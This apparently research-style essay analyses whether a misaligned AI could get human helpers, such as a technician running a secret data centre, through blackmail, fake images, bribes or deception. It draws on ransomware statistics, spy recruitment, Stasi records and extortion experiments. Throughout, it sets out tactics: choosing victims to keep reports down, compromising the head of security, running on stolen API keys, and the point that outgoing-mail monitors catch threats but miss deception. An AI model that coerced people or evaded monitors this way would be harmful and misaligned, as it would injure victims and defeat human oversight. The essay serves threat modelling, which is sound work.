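The sums sought have also grown. A Russian-speaking criminal stole about 26 gigabytes of data from one victim and hoped to get $1.5 million to $2.5 million by ransoming or selling it. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and decided how to make money from them. Anthropic found no case in which the AI had chosen extortion for its own purposes.

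Arete (2026), a company that helps organisations respond to cyberattacks, also reported that gangs appeared to be using AI more often to search stolen data for the most valuable leverage. Previously, a person with a terabyte of stolen documents could read only a tiny part of them before the victim's deadline.

Anthropic argues that AI reduces the cost of an attack but leaves the possible payoff largely unchanged. Let *D* be the demand, *p* the chance that the victim pays it, and *k* the cost of the attack. Ignoring the risk of arrest, the attack is worthwhile if

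*pD* > *k*, or equivalently *D* > *k*/*p*.

Suppose 15 per cent of victims pay, and an attack takes $30,000 worth of skilled labour. The criminal then has to demand more than $200,000 to make a profit, which rules out most small organisations. If AI reduces the cost to $3,000, any demand above $20,000 is profitable, and a dental practice or a village charity becomes a worthwhile target.

Nobody knows what share of extortion now involves AI. Anthropic chose its most notable cases to publish, and it can see only the misuse of its own models. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* discusses 832 accounts in Anthropic's data, of which 67.3 per cent used AI to write malicious software and 6.5 per cent used it to help them move through a network they had broken into. The law firm notes that more sophisticated criminals may avoid Anthropic's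 monitoring by running open models on their own machines.

### Paying for a key and paying for silence

The number of victims is rising. Pogorelec (2026), in *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay*, reports a record 2,830 in the third quarter of 2026. It is unclear how much of the rise is due to AI.

Figures for "ransomware" usually combine payments to unlock files with payments to stop attackers from releasing files they copied but did not lock. Coveware, which negotiates with extortionists for victims, separates the two. Its owner, Veeam, sells backup software and so benefits when organisations prepare to recover without paying.

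According to Veeam's *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* (2026), 19 per cent of Coveware's clients paid in the second quarter of 2026, down from 36 per cent two years earlier and the lowest rate on record. Of the clients whose data had only been copied, 15 per cent paid. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that both rates rose slightly in the third quarter, but nearly 80 per cent of cases still ended without payment.

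Locked files seem to put more pressure on victims. Coveware's *Patch management goes from hard to ludicrous in the agentic AI era* (2026) reports that a disproportionate share of payments in the first quarter of 2026 went to groups that mainly lock files. Sophos (2026), a security company, found that 48 per cent of victims with locked files paid. The rate was highest among state and local governments, at 72 per cent. Sophos's figures come from a survey rather than from negotiations, so the gap between 48 and 15 per cent partly reflects a difference in method.

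There are still good reasons to expect a real gap. A victim who pays for a decryption key can test it immediately, but one who pays for silence has to rely on the kind of promise criminals have often broken. Silence may also be worth less than it seems, because paying rarely removes a company's legal duty to tell regulators and customers about the theft. In Ellsberg's terms, payment leaves *r* high and avoids only part of *h*. A recent leak of chat logs from the Silent Ransom Group, a gang that steals data without locking it, exposed several victims who had paid to keep their cases secret.

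Victims used to pay for silence more often. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) estimates that nearly 25 per cent of victims paid in the CL0P gang's first mass data theft, which hit more than 100 organisations and probably earned the gang tens of millions of dollars.

Some stolen data can still bring in large ransoms. The Silent Ransom Group targeted law firms, which depend on keeping clients' secrets, and the large ransoms it collected helped push the average payment reported by Coveware up to $1.9 million in the second quarter of 2026, while the median fell to $150,000. An AI that can find the most damaging document in an archive would help a criminal get one of the larger payments.

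The wider totals come from Chainalysis, which sells tools for tracing cryptocurrency. It puts ransomware payments in 2025 at about $820 million, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Chainalysis expects this to reach about $900 million as it identifies more payments, slightly more than the $892 million it now counts for 2024. Attackers claimed 50 per cent more victims in 2025, but only 28 per cent of victims paid. Even if the total reaches $900 million, income per claimed victim fell by about a third. However, the median payment rose by 368 per cent to nearly $60,000, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*.

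A smaller set of cases shows the same pattern. The security company GuidePoint handled 29 negotiations in the third quarter of 2026, and about six of the clients paid, compared with half of 18 clients a year earlier. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, according to *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026). Many of these clients had insurance, which can affect the decision to pay.

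For the technician with the old email about stolen drives, the 15 per cent figure is a better comparison than the 48 per cent figure, because the AI is offering to stay silent, not to decrypt data. Even 15 per cent may be too low, because she has to decide alone, while companies can call on lawyers, insurers and professional negotiators. But she may also be less likely to comply than a company, because she has to do something for the AI until Friday, while a company that pays a ransom only has to send money.

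### Fabricated pictures and people who are not missing

Individuals are more likely to face sextortion, in which someone threatens to share sexual images of them. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 89,129 extortion complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center in 2025, with reported losses of $122.5 million. Of these, 1,764 complaints mentioned AI, with losses of $2.9 million, or about 2 per cent of both totals.

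The centre also received more than 75,000 submissions about sextortion and passed on more than 5,700 involving minors to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. The FBI doesn't report how many involved fabricated images, so the 75,000 is not a count of AI cases. The figure of 1,764 probably undercounts extortion that used AI, because victims will usually know that a picture of them is fake but may not know that a chatbot wrote the messages.

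Fabricating damaging material gives a blackmailer leverage over somebody who has no secrets. An AI that needed a particular technician's cooperation might find nothing damaging in her email, but it could make a sexual picture of her from an ordinary photograph. The FBI notes that in some sextortion cases the criminal's first message is a threat, and the criminal claims to have a revealing picture of the victim. A criminal who has no such picture can now make one with AI.

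A fake is weaker leverage than a real secret in some ways. The technician could truthfully tell her employer that the picture was fake, but she couldn't honestly deny selling the drives. Obeying would also protect her less, since anyone who can make one fake picture can make another. Many victims may still comply, because a picture can humiliate them even if people suspect it is fake.

Criminals also fake kidnappings to demand ransoms. The FBI's *Criminals Using Altered Proof-of-Life Media to Extort Victims in Virtual Kidnapping* (2025) describes criminals who alter photographs from social media to look like proof that a kidnapped person is alive. They text a relative, threaten violence and demand immediate payment. The warning covers altered photographs in general, but the FBI lists it in the AI section of its annual report. In a related scam, criminals clone a family member's voice and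 pretend that the person is in distress. Victims reported losing more than $5 million to such "distress" scams in 2025.

These threats stop working once the victim reaches the supposed hostage by phone, so the criminals have good reason to demand money at once. An AI that used such a threat to make a technician leave a server on until Friday would need her to be unable to reach her relative for days.

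### Threats earn less than lies

In the FBI's figures, reported losses from AI-related deception were far larger than those from AI-related threats. People who mentioned AI in their complaints reported losing $893 million in total. Investment scams accounted for $632 million of that, and extortion for about a third of 1 per cent. The average loss was about $145,000 per AI-related investment complaint and about $1,700 per AI-related extortion complaint.

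This supports the view that a capable AI could get more from people by deceiving them than by threatening them. A victim who believes in an investment may gratefully keep sending money for months, while an extortion victim wants to stop paying as soon as possible.

The real difference is probably smaller, because the complaints leave out most of what companies pay. American victims reported only $32 million in ransomware losses to the centre, while Chainalysis traced $820 million in payments worldwide. Only 16 ransomware complaints mentioned AI, and none reported any losses. A company may also be unable to tell that its attacker used an AI agent.

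### Demands for more than money

Nearly all the demands in these cases were for money. Money suits an extortionist because almost any victim can provide some, sending it takes no skill or enthusiasm, and the extortionist can see immediately whether it has arrived.

Sextortion is the main exception. The FBI describes criminals who threaten children to get more sexual images, which give the criminals more leverage, much as the technician's first favour would give the AI more leverage over her. An online network called "764" coerces children into harming themselves or animals on live video, and some victims have died. These crimes show that threats made from a distance can compel repeated acts, not just payments. But the victims are mostly young and frightened, and the criminals can watch them obey. Someone secretly running a data centre for an AI would have to use their own judgement for months,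 often where the AI couldn't see them.

When extortion gangs need help from an organisation's staff, they often pay or deceive them. In 2025 a member of the Medusa gang offered a BBC employee 15 per cent of a future ransom, and later 25 per cent, for access to the broadcaster's network through his work computer. The Silent Ransom Group telephones employees while posing as technical support, and has sent people into law offices to pose as IT staff. The gangs reserve their threats for the owners of the data. This suggests that professional extortionists see advantages in methods other than threats when they need cooperation, though it doesn't prove that threatening an insider would fail.

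An AI could likewise extort money from strangers and use it to pay the people whose help it needed. If it demanded $75,000 from each of 17 organisations, and each had a 15 per cent chance of paying, it would collect about $190,000 on average, enough for about 95 bribes of $2,000. The organisations that refused might call the police, who would probably look for an ordinary gang.

A misaligned AI might not need to coerce anyone to get computing power. The ShinyHunters affiliates stole the keys that companies use to pay for AI services, and used one for about three weeks to attack other organisations at its owner's expense. A misaligned AI could run on stolen accounts too, although it would have to keep finding new ones as the owners noticed the bills.

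## How reliable coerced helpers are

An extortion gang needs only its victim's money, but an AI that forced someone to run a secret data centre would also need that person to work well. A coerced helper, someone who works for the threatener because of a threat, may work slowly or badly, or stop when nobody is looking. Economists have studied this problem mainly in slavery and serfdom, and intelligence services have studied it in their own agents.

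### Effort and care

*Slavery and Supervision in Comparative Perspective* (Fenoaltea 1984) distinguishes work that mostly needs effort from work that mostly needs care. Fear of pain can make people work harder than ordinary rewards would, but somebody has to watch them, and frightened or resentful people tend to be careless. An overseer can see at once that a field hand has stopped digging, but it is much harder to see whether he has pruned a vine properly, and the damage from bad pruning may not show until the next year. Fenoaltea uses this difference to explain why slave owners relied on punishment in some occupations and on rewards, including the prospect of freedom, in others.

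Slave owners also reorganised work so that they could watch it. According to the National Humanities Center, plantations divided cultivation into simple tasks that an overseer could supervise closely. Field hands worked in step under an overseer or driver who carried a whip.

Ellsberg's condition for giving in, *q* − *r* > *c*/*h*, shows why watching a coerced helper matters. Suppose the technician already works for the AI and is deciding how carefully to do a repair. The extra trouble of taking care is *c*, the harm the punishment would do her is *h*, the chance that the AI punishes her if she is careless is *q*, and the chance that it punishes her even if she is careful is *r*. If *c* is 10 and *h* is 100, she will take care only if *q* exceeds *r* by more than 0.10.

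When the job is to leave a server on, the AI knows immediately if she switches it off, so the gap can be close to 1. But a careful attempt to trace and repair an intermittent fault can fail through bad luck. If careful repairs fail 45 per cent of the time and careless ones 50 per cent, and the AI punishes every failure, the gap is only 0.05, and she has no reason to take care. The AI could threaten something worse than 200, but she would face an almost even chance of suffering it however well she worked, which would give her a strong reason to escape.

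### Guns and wages

Coercion can still make people work harder. Acemoglu and Wolitzky (2011), in *The Economics of Labor Coercion*, model an employer whose project succeeds with probability *a*, which depends on the worker's effort. The employer pays a wage *w* if the project succeeds and imposes a punishment *p* if it fails. Before offering these terms, the employer can also spend money on "guns", *g*, which make it worse for the worker to refuse. If the effort costs the worker *E*, and the next-best option is worth *u*, the worker accepts when

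*aw* − (1 − *a*)*p* − *E* ≥ *u* − *g*.

Suppose the employer wants an 80 per cent chance of success. The effort this takes costs the worker 32, and the worker's next-best option is worth 20. The worker will try hard enough only if success is worth 80 more to the worker than failure, so *w* + *p* = 80. Without guns, the employer has to offer a wage of 68 and can threaten a punishment of only 12, because the worker would refuse a harsher contract. With *g* = 40, a wage of 28 and a punishment of 52 produce the same effort. The employer's average wage bill falls from about 54 to 22. Because the employer now pays less for success, it has a reason to demand more effort.

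For an AI, the technician's old email works like a gun, because it makes refusing more costly for her.

In the model, the employer can see whether the project succeeded, and the worker chooses only how hard to try, so it doesn't cover a worker who quietly sabotages the project or goes to the police. In an earlier version of the paper, Acemoglu and Wolitzky predict that coercion is more viable where workers don't have to make investments specific to one employer. The technician, for example, would have little reason to learn the layout of a secret data centre if the knowledge only made her more useful to her blackmailer.

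Skilled people may also be harder to keep through threats. Blattman's *the economics of child soldiering* (2010), a blog post about a paper he wrote with Bernd Beber, describes their theory of why some rebel groups coerce recruits while others reward them. In this theory, able people know they have good alternatives and run away if coerced, so threats mostly keep the less able. Blackmail is harder to escape than an army camp because the secret can still be exposed after the victim changes jobs. An engineer with savings and a good lawyer can still confess and start again more easily than a cleaner can, but the engineer also has a successful career to lose.

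### What recruiters of spies prefer

Spying resembles the work an AI might want from an insider, because the agent has to keep an ordinary job, use judgement and hide the arrangement from colleagues, sometimes for years. Burkett's *An Alternative Framework for Agent Recruitment* (2013), published in a CIA journal, lists the traditional motives as money, ideology, coercion and ego. Burkett writes that CIA training actively discourages coercion, which often produces angry agents who do just enough to avoid punishment and may double-cross or attack the officer running them. The FBI and the police do pressure informants by offering a choice between cooperation and jail, but they work in their own country with the law behind them. A CIA officer abroad may be breaking local law just by meeting an agent, and an AI in hiding would be closer to that position.

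Burkett wants recruiters to rely instead on six principles from the psychologist Robert Cialdini, such as returning favours, building on small commitments and being likeable. The article's best example is a KGB recruitment. In 1985 Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, walked into the Soviet embassy in Washington and offered some information for $50,000, intending to do this only once. Victor Cherkashin, the KGB's counterintelligence chief there, could have threatened to expose Ames, but he paid him, told him that his safety was the KGB's only concern, and asked which agents inside the KGB might give him away. Ames named almost all the CIA's sources in the Soviet Union and went on spying until his arrest in 1994. A man under threat might have named only a few, and Cherkashin would have had trouble telling how many were missing.

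The story about Ames comes from Cherkashin's memoir, and Burkett doesn't compare the output of coerced agents with that of other agents. Ames also cooperated partly out of fear, since he wanted protection from the people he named. But he feared the CIA, and the KGB was offering to help him.

Coercion is seldom a motive in the American spy cases. Katherine Herbig's 2017 study for PERSEREC, a research centre of the US Defense Department, covers 209 Americans who spied, or tried to, between 1947 and 2015. Money was the only or main motive for 102 of them, and coercion for five, all of whom began before 1980. In total, coercion played at least some part for 11 people.

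Many of the 209 volunteered rather than being recruited. Of those who began before 1980, 33 were recruited. If all five coerced spies were among those 33, coercion accounts for about 15 per cent of recruitment in those years. The true figure could be higher, because agents who confess early may never appear in public records, or lower, because spies who have been caught have a reason to claim they were coerced.

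### Informants for the Stasi

The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, left unusually detailed records of why people worked for it. Müller-Enbergs (2023), in *Motivation for Intelligence-Service Work*, collects counts from its files and from its West German opponents. The shares attributed to pressure vary enormously:

| People counted | Date | Share attributed to pressure |
|---|---|---|
| Americans who spied or tried to | 1947–2015 | 2% as main motive, 5% as any motive |
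| West Germans spying for the Stasi, in its own files | 1988 | Under 1% |
| Known Stasi agents, according to West German counter-intelligence | 1960 | 43% |
| East German recruitments, according to West German officials | 1965 | 70% |
| Stasi informants in the Potsdam region | 1967 | 23.4% as a main motive, 45.5% as a main or secondary one |
| Informers among prisoners | 1987 | 55% |

Müller-Enbergs distrusts the West German figures because they came from agents who had been caught and would have wanted to claim they were forced. The period also matters because the Stasi relied heavily on compromising material in the 1950s and 1960s, when it could threaten to reveal a Nazi past, and later shifted towards money. The figure for prisoners is uncertain because they said they wanted to "make amends", a phrase the Stasi also used as a euphemism for blackmail.

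By its own figures, the Stasi used pressure most often where people had the least freedom to refuse. It did so frequently in prisons, less often with ordinary East Germans, and rarely with West Germans, who could go to their own police. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts the same pattern, because coercion is less worthwhile when people have better alternatives. The technician can also go to the police, so her situation is more like the West Germans' than the prisoners'.

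The Potsdam figures come from a 1967 dissertation by Manfred Hempel, a senior Stasi officer, who also looked at how well the informants worked. Those who served mainly because of pressure did significantly worse than average in carrying out tasks, secrecy, honesty, initiative and reliability. Informants who served for personal advantage also tended to do worse, though the link was weaker. Those who felt a sense of duty did best. Hempel concluded that pressure helped recruit people but then damaged their work.

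Hempel's dissertation is the most direct comparison of coerced, paid and persuaded helpers, but it has serious weaknesses. Hempel wrote it at the Stasi's own college, which would have welcomed a finding that socialist conviction produced the best informants. Müller-Enbergs notes that it doesn't give the number of people studied. The coerced informants may also have worked badly because they were unwilling from the start, which is why the Stasi had to threaten them. This last problem matters less for an AI, since it too would mostly threaten people who didn't want to help.

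Some coerced informants seem to have become willing over time. By the time of the survey, the share who gave threats as a main motive had fallen from 23.4 to 12.6 per cent, while the share who felt a moral duty had risen from 49.1 to 70.4 per cent. Hempel credited political education and the experience of the work itself. But the survey missed informants who had already quit, and anyone answering a secret police questionnaire had good reason to sound loyal.

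Paid agents posed a different danger because they could change sides for more money. The Stasi's foreign intelligence branch therefore gathered compromising material on them too, and gave them political training. An AI could likewise pay the technician for her work and keep the old email in reserve in case somebody offered her more.

### Playing against an extortionist program

Burkett and Hempel describe people coerced by other people. *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma* (Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski, 2014) reports an experiment in which the extortionist was a computer program. Each participant played the prisoner's dilemma against a program for 60 rounds. In a standard version of the game, two players who cooperate get 30 cents each and two who refuse get 10 cents each. If only one cooperates, that player gets nothing and the other gets 50 cents.

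*Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games* (2021) describes the four strategies the programs used. Two were extortionate and responded to each participant's moves so that the person gained only a third or two-thirds as much as the program, compared with what each would get if both always refused to cooperate. The other two were generous and took the larger share of any loss when cooperation fell short.

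With the payoffs above, somebody who always cooperated with the harsher extortionist would average about 19 cents a round, while the program would make about 37. Somebody who always refused would get 10, so a person who cares only about money does best by cooperating. But each cent a person gives up by refusing costs the program three, which makes refusal a cheap way to punish the program.

The extortionate programs did better than every one of their human opponents, but earned less on average than the generous programs because many people refused to cooperate fully. The Max Planck Society's *Extortioners are only temporarily successful* points out that this punishment would probably make a human extortionist give in, but the program carried on extorting.

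Persistent extortion can pay off if the game lasts long enough. In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) ran much longer games and told participants that they were playing a computer. The extortionate strategy earned more than the generous one in these games. In an earlier version of the study, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2015) reported that people became more cooperative over time with both programs, and ended up cooperating with the extortionate one about as much as with the generous one. Participants may have learned that a machine would not feel their punishment. An AI could benefit from the same resignation if its victims knew it was an AI.

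Power also affects whether extortion works. In *Asymmetric Power Boosts Extortion in an Economic Experiment* (2016), one member of each group could replace another member every ten rounds. Of the 29 people who had this power, 13 became extortionists. They averaged 27.1 cents, compared with 22.1 for those who didn't, and their partners averaged only 16.1. Without such power, human extortionists did poorly. *Extortion strategies resist disciplining when higher competitiveness is rewarded with extra gain* (2019) found that extortion was profitable only because the researchers gave a €10 bonus for beating the other player. *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff* (D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo, 2021) found that extortion succeeded only in games where giving in was the victim's best reply to a player who refused to change strategy, and that cooperation collapsed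 in other games.

These experiments probably exaggerate how often people would defy a real threat, because defiance cost the players only a few euros. They also don't test whether people would do bad work while pretending to cooperate, as a coerced technician could. Players could only cooperate or refuse, and the other side saw their choice immediately.

### One day at the Northern Bank

Under a severe enough threat, people can do a difficult job well for a short time. On Sunday 19 December 2004, armed men took over the homes of two officials of the Northern Bank in Northern Ireland. They held the officials' families hostage and told the two to go to work at the bank's Belfast headquarters the next day as if nothing had happened. Both did so, surrounded by colleagues. That evening one of them carried about £1 million out of the building in a sports bag and handed it over, apparently as a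 test. The two then helped load cash from the vault into a van, which made two trips. The gang stole about £26.5 million and released the hostages that night.

The officials had to use their keys, their authority and their knowledge of the bank, and stay calm enough that nobody asked questions. In Ellsberg's terms, the harm threatened for refusing (*h*) was the death of their families, while the bank bore most of the loss from complying (*c*). The gang could check quickly whether the men had obeyed, and needed them for only about a day. But it also needed enough people to guard two households. An AI could not do that without human accomplices, and a faked kidnapping would seldom stay convincing for a whole day.

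Someone who helps under threat may later be suspected of having helped willingly. Prosecutors accused one of the two officials of being part of the plot, and a judge acquitted him in 2008. A technician who expected the same suspicion would have to include it in *c*.

### Paid first, blackmailed later

Since 2024, Ukraine's security service has accused Russian agents of using Telegram to recruit Ukrainians, many of them teenagers, for sabotage. A recruiter typically offers money for a small job, such as photographing a building or setting fire to a vehicle. When a recruit wants to stop, the recruiter may threaten to send evidence of the earlier jobs to the Ukrainian police. The jobs give the recruiter material for blackmail even if the recruit had no secrets before.

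An AI could recruit in the same way, without meeting anyone. It could pay a stranger to collect a parcel and reveal only later that the parcel was stolen.

However, these recruits mostly do crude work, and their handlers seem to treat them as disposable. In March 2025, a bomb that two teenagers were carrying exploded in Ivano-Frankivsk, killing a 17-year-old and badly injuring a 15-year-old. Ukrainian authorities said that Russian agents had recruited the pair online and set off the bomb remotely. Ukraine is at war with Russia and has an interest in publicising such cases, and suspects have an interest in claiming they were blackmailed. If the account is right, obeying did not protect the teenagers, and each case that becomes public gives other recruits a reason to refuse.

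Unreliable helpers are good enough for sabotage because the recruiter can try several people and needs only one to succeed. They are poorly suited to keeping a data centre running, because one person's mistake can shut it down.

### When an AI does the watching

Fenoaltea's argument depends on the cost of supervision, and AI could make supervision very cheap. A human overseer can watch only a few people and has to sleep. An AI could assign a copy of itself to each helper, follow her work through her phone's camera and the building's sensors, and read every message she sent from a work account.

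This would help most with careful work, because the AI could judge how the technician did a repair and not just whether it succeeded. Suppose it recognises careless work 80 per cent of the time and mistakes careful work for careless 10 per cent of the time. The gap between *q* and *r* then rises from 0.05 to 0.70, so a punishment of a little over 14 is enough to make her take care, where before it had to exceed 200.

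The AI could also do what the plantations did and break the job into simple steps. It might tell the technician through an earpiece which panel to open and which cable to pull, and check each step before giving her the next. That way it would depend much less on her skill and goodwill. But this works only if the AI already knows what to do. It couldn't script a whole conversation with a suspicious manager, and she could ruin the conversation with her tone of voice if she didn't want to be convincing.

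Blackmail is also badly suited to punishing small lapses, because an AI that reveals a secret over one loose cable has used up its leverage. Revealing the secret in parts would only use it up more slowly. A plantation overseer, by contrast, could punish a worker and still threaten him the next day. Pay is easier to adjust than blackmail, because an AI that watched a helper all day could pay her $100 for each good day's work and withhold it for each bad one. Cheap supervision therefore makes paid helpers more reliable too, and may improve their reliability more than that of coerced helpers.

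An AI could also manage its helpers warmly. SCSP's *The Digital Case Officer* (2025), an American think tank's report on using AI to recruit and handle spies, covers persuasive dialogue, software that responds to emotions, and digital personas. These are tools for building the sort of relationship Burkett recommends, and AI models can already be very persuasive in a short conversation.

Even if an AI watches a coerced helper constantly, it can't make her volunteer what she knows. A technician who wanted the data centre to survive would warn the AI that the landlord had started asking about the electricity bill. One working under threat could hear the same question in a corridor where the AI had no microphone, and not mention it.

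## Whether coercion is detected and resisted more than concealment

A resentful helper can also go to the police, which is a common reason for expecting a capable AI to hide instead of making threats. This argument usually combines two claims, that people notice threats sooner and that threats provoke more resistance. Either can be true without the other. In 1958, a bank teller threatened with a glass of "acid" knew about the threat at once and handed over the money anyway. Japan hid its plan to attack Pearl Harbor until the attack began, and the American public then supported going to war.

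### What the victim has to hide

If an AI threatens to reveal that a technician stole from her employer, she knows at once that she has an enemy, whereas a forged email from her manager would not alert her. But she can't get help against the blackmailer without admitting the theft, which gives her a reason to protect it. She would have no such reason to keep quiet about the forged email, and could expose it by accident just by complaining about it to someone.

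Whether coercion or concealment is safer for the AI probably depends on how long it needs the cooperation to last. Suppose that each week there is a 5 per cent chance that two people compare what they were told and uncover the lie. The chance of exposure is then 40 per cent after ten weeks and 93 per cent after a year. A blackmail victim may be most likely to talk in the first few days, because once she has done what the AI wants, she would have to confess to that too. Lying therefore looks safer for a favour that takes a few days, but if the AI needs a secret data centre to run for a year, a frightened accomplice might keep quiet longer than a deceived one.

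Blackmail is also easier to catch than concealment if somebody is monitoring the AI. A threat has to be clear enough for the victim to understand, so a monitor that reads the AI's outgoing mail should usually detect it too, and could stop it before it arrived. The same monitor might miss a deceptive email that postpones a job by a week, because it looks like ordinary business.

### How many people can keep quiet

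Suppose an AI threatens *n* people, and each independently reports the threat with probability *p*. The chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

Suppose each target independently has a probability *p* of reporting the coercion. The values of *p* here are only illustrative. With ten targets, the chance of at least one report is 89 per cent if *p* = 0.2 and 18 per cent if *p* = 0.02. A report becomes more likely than not at the fourth target in the first case and at the thirty-fifth in the second. Even at the lower value, an AI that coerced fifty people would face a 64 per cent chance of at least one report.

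Victims may not decide independently, though. They might all work for a company that punishes people who bring bad news, or have heard that the police do nothing about blackmail. Suppose there is an even chance that some shared influence like this exists, in which case each victim reports with probability 0.02, and that otherwise each reports with probability 0.38. The average is still 0.2, but the chance of at least one report falls from 89 per cent to 59 per cent. If all ten always made the same choice, it would be only 20 per cent. An AI could choose its victims to exploit this, for example by threatening ten people who took part in the same fraud, since each would have nine colleagues urging silence.

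Victims who have kept silent can also come forward all at once, because a victim who learns of others has less reason to feel ashamed, and investigators find several matching complaints much easier to believe than one.

The AI could also look for one well-placed person. If a single executive can keep the server running, the AI has to make only one threat, and at *p* = 0.2 it faces a 20 per cent chance of a report, compared with 89 per cent for ten threats. Somebody who handles complaints could suppress reports. Suppose the AI threatens ten employees and also blackmails the head of security, who then buries three-quarters of their reports. Even with a one in five chance that the head of security speaks up, the chance that the threats come to light falls to about 52 per cent. But people in these positions are also the best placed to switch the AI off.

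A report also has to reach someone who takes it seriously and considers that the sender might be an AI. If half the reports reached such a person, the chance of discovery with ten targets and *p* = 0.2 would be 65 per cent.

### What real victims do

Research on sextortion gives a rough idea of how often people who are threatened tell someone. *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025), by the charity Thorn, surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20, and 285 of them said somebody had threatened to share a sexual image of them before they turned 18. Fight the New Drug, a campaign group, cites a Thorn finding that about one in seven victims never told anyone.

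So most victims told somebody, but telling a friend or a parent does not by itself alert the police. If six in seven of an AI's victims confided in someone, and one confidant in twenty alerted the authorities, *p* would be about 0.04. With ten victims, the chance of at least one report would be roughly 35 per cent.

*Youth Perspectives on Online Safety, 2025* (2026), a more recent survey by the charity Thorn, covers a wider range of experiences. It polled 1,003 Americans aged 9 to 17 in November and December 2025. One in five of those who had had a sexual interaction online, which includes receiving sexual messages or requests for nude pictures, told nobody about it. Many more used online tools such as blocking and reporting (87 per cent) than turned to people offline (46 per cent). Fifteen per cent asked an AI tool for advice, which would be a poor choice for someone being blackmailed by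 another copy of the same model.

Shame is one reason victims stay silent, and Thorn found that it had become a more common one in 2025. Extortionists also use fear of the authorities. In the earlier survey, 30 per cent of victims said that the extortionist had threatened to get them into trouble with their family, school or the police. The technician has committed a theft, and so would have more reason than most teenagers to believe such a threat.

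Victims may also doubt that reporting will help. The UK Safer Internet Centre's *Sextortion Report* looked at 127 people who had come to the centre for support, about 85 per cent of them men. Many were unhappy with how the police had responded, and only one perpetrator went to prison. Because all of them had asked for help, the report can't show how many other victims stayed silent. Official totals can't show this either. NCJTC, an American centre that trains police, counts more than 80,000 sextortion reports to the national CyberTipline in 2025, but the tipline receives reports from technology companies as well as victims.

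The figures for companies appear to contradict one another. In a survey for Sophos' *The Role of Law Enforcement in Remediating Ransomware Attacks* (2024), 97 per cent of organisations hit by ransomware said they had told the police or another official body. Australia had the lowest rate of any country, at 90 per cent. But according to Computer Weekly's *UK businesses fear stigma of ransomware*, only 323 British organisations reported an attack to Report Fraud, the national service run by the City of London Police, between April 2025 and March 2026. Their reported losses came to £270,000, or about £840 each, which seems implausibly low given what ransomware usually costs.

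Part of the explanation may be that a British company can tell a regulator or the National Cyber Security Centre without contacting Report Fraud. Sophos also relied on companies' own accounts, and a company that had hidden an attack from the police might not admit it in a survey, so the 97 per cent is probably too high as an estimate for all victims. The 323 is a count from one service and doesn't give a rate.

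Companies are much less willing to tell the public. Okoone's *Ransomware attacks surge while most go unreported* cites 2025 figures from the security firm BlackFog. Victims or others publicly disclosed 1,174 attacks that year, and gangs listed another 7,079 victims on the dark web. By that count, about 86 per cent of attacks were never publicly disclosed. The gangs listed those victims to put pressure on them. A hidden AI would not, so investigators would lose a source of information they have about ordinary extortion.

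None of these groups is much like the technician. Companies have lawyers and often a legal duty to report, and they usually have less to be ashamed of than she does. Teenagers have parents who may notice something is wrong. Any value of *p* between 0.02 and 0.5 seems defensible for an adult with a guilty secret, and that range is wide enough to support almost any conclusion about ten victims.

### Refusing the demand

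Whether people report a threat doesn't determine whether they give in to it. Most ransomware victims refuse to pay, as Coveware's figures showed. IDM's *Ransom Payments Surge as Ransomware Groups Multiply* describes a report by S-RM and FGS Global in which the share who paid rose from 14 to 24 per cent in 2025, though about three-quarters still didn't pay.

Governments give in to threats more often than that. Sechser (2011), in *Militarized Compellent Threats, 1918–2001*, collected 210 cases in which one state explicitly demanded that another make a material change to the status quo, and threatened military force if it refused. The target complied in full in 87 cases, or 41.4 per cent. Sechser doesn't count cases where the threatener took what it wanted by force as compliance, as when the United States and its allies drove Iraq out of Kuwait.

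Other estimates are lower. Pauly's book puts the success rate for strong states at about a third, and Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, find that nuclear compellence succeeds about 30 per cent of the time. These estimates depend heavily on the definition used. Bratton, in *When Is Coercion Successful?*, complains that scholars use different definitions and often reach contrasting verdicts on the same case.

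Stronger states did worse in Sechser's data. States that spent more on their armed forces than the target got full compliance 36 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for those that spent less. States with nuclear weapons succeeded in only 18 per cent of their threats against states without them, compared with 46 per cent in all other cases. Sechser has argued elsewhere that a target has more reason to stand firm against a powerful opponent because more of its reputation is at stake. If so, a government might resist a very capable AI more stubbornly than a weak one, because it would expect the first concession to lead to many others. But these are simple comparisons, and weak states may threaten only when they are fairly sure of winning, while strong ones may ask for more.

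Threats also worked better when the threatener mobilised troops or held conspicuous manoeuvres, succeeding half the time rather than one time in eight. An AI might similarly strengthen its threat by causing a blackout as a demonstration. The AI could then no longer stay hidden, but the target might be less likely to resist.

Sechser's figures apply best to an AI that already has a protected base and openly threatens a government. Even then the fit is imperfect, because states have long experience of one another and the dataset leaves out threats to or from rebels, terrorists and other non-state groups. The figures are very little help in predicting how the technician would respond, since he or she has no army and no public to answer to. There is also no comparable dataset of secret operations, so the 59 per cent failure rate can't show that governments resist threats more than they resist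 trickery.

### When threats make people angrier

Threats are supposed to weaken a target's resolve by making resistance more harmful to the target. Dafoe, Hatz and Zhang (2019), in *Coercion and Provocation*, tested whether coercion can strengthen resolve instead. In February 2016 they asked 1,761 Americans to read about a dispute with China over access to the East China Sea. Forty per cent of those who read only the background supported using military force to back up the American claims, compared with 64 per cent of those who also read that China had deliberately shot down an American plane and killed the pilot. The second group was also more willing to accept economic losses, military deaths and a risk of war.

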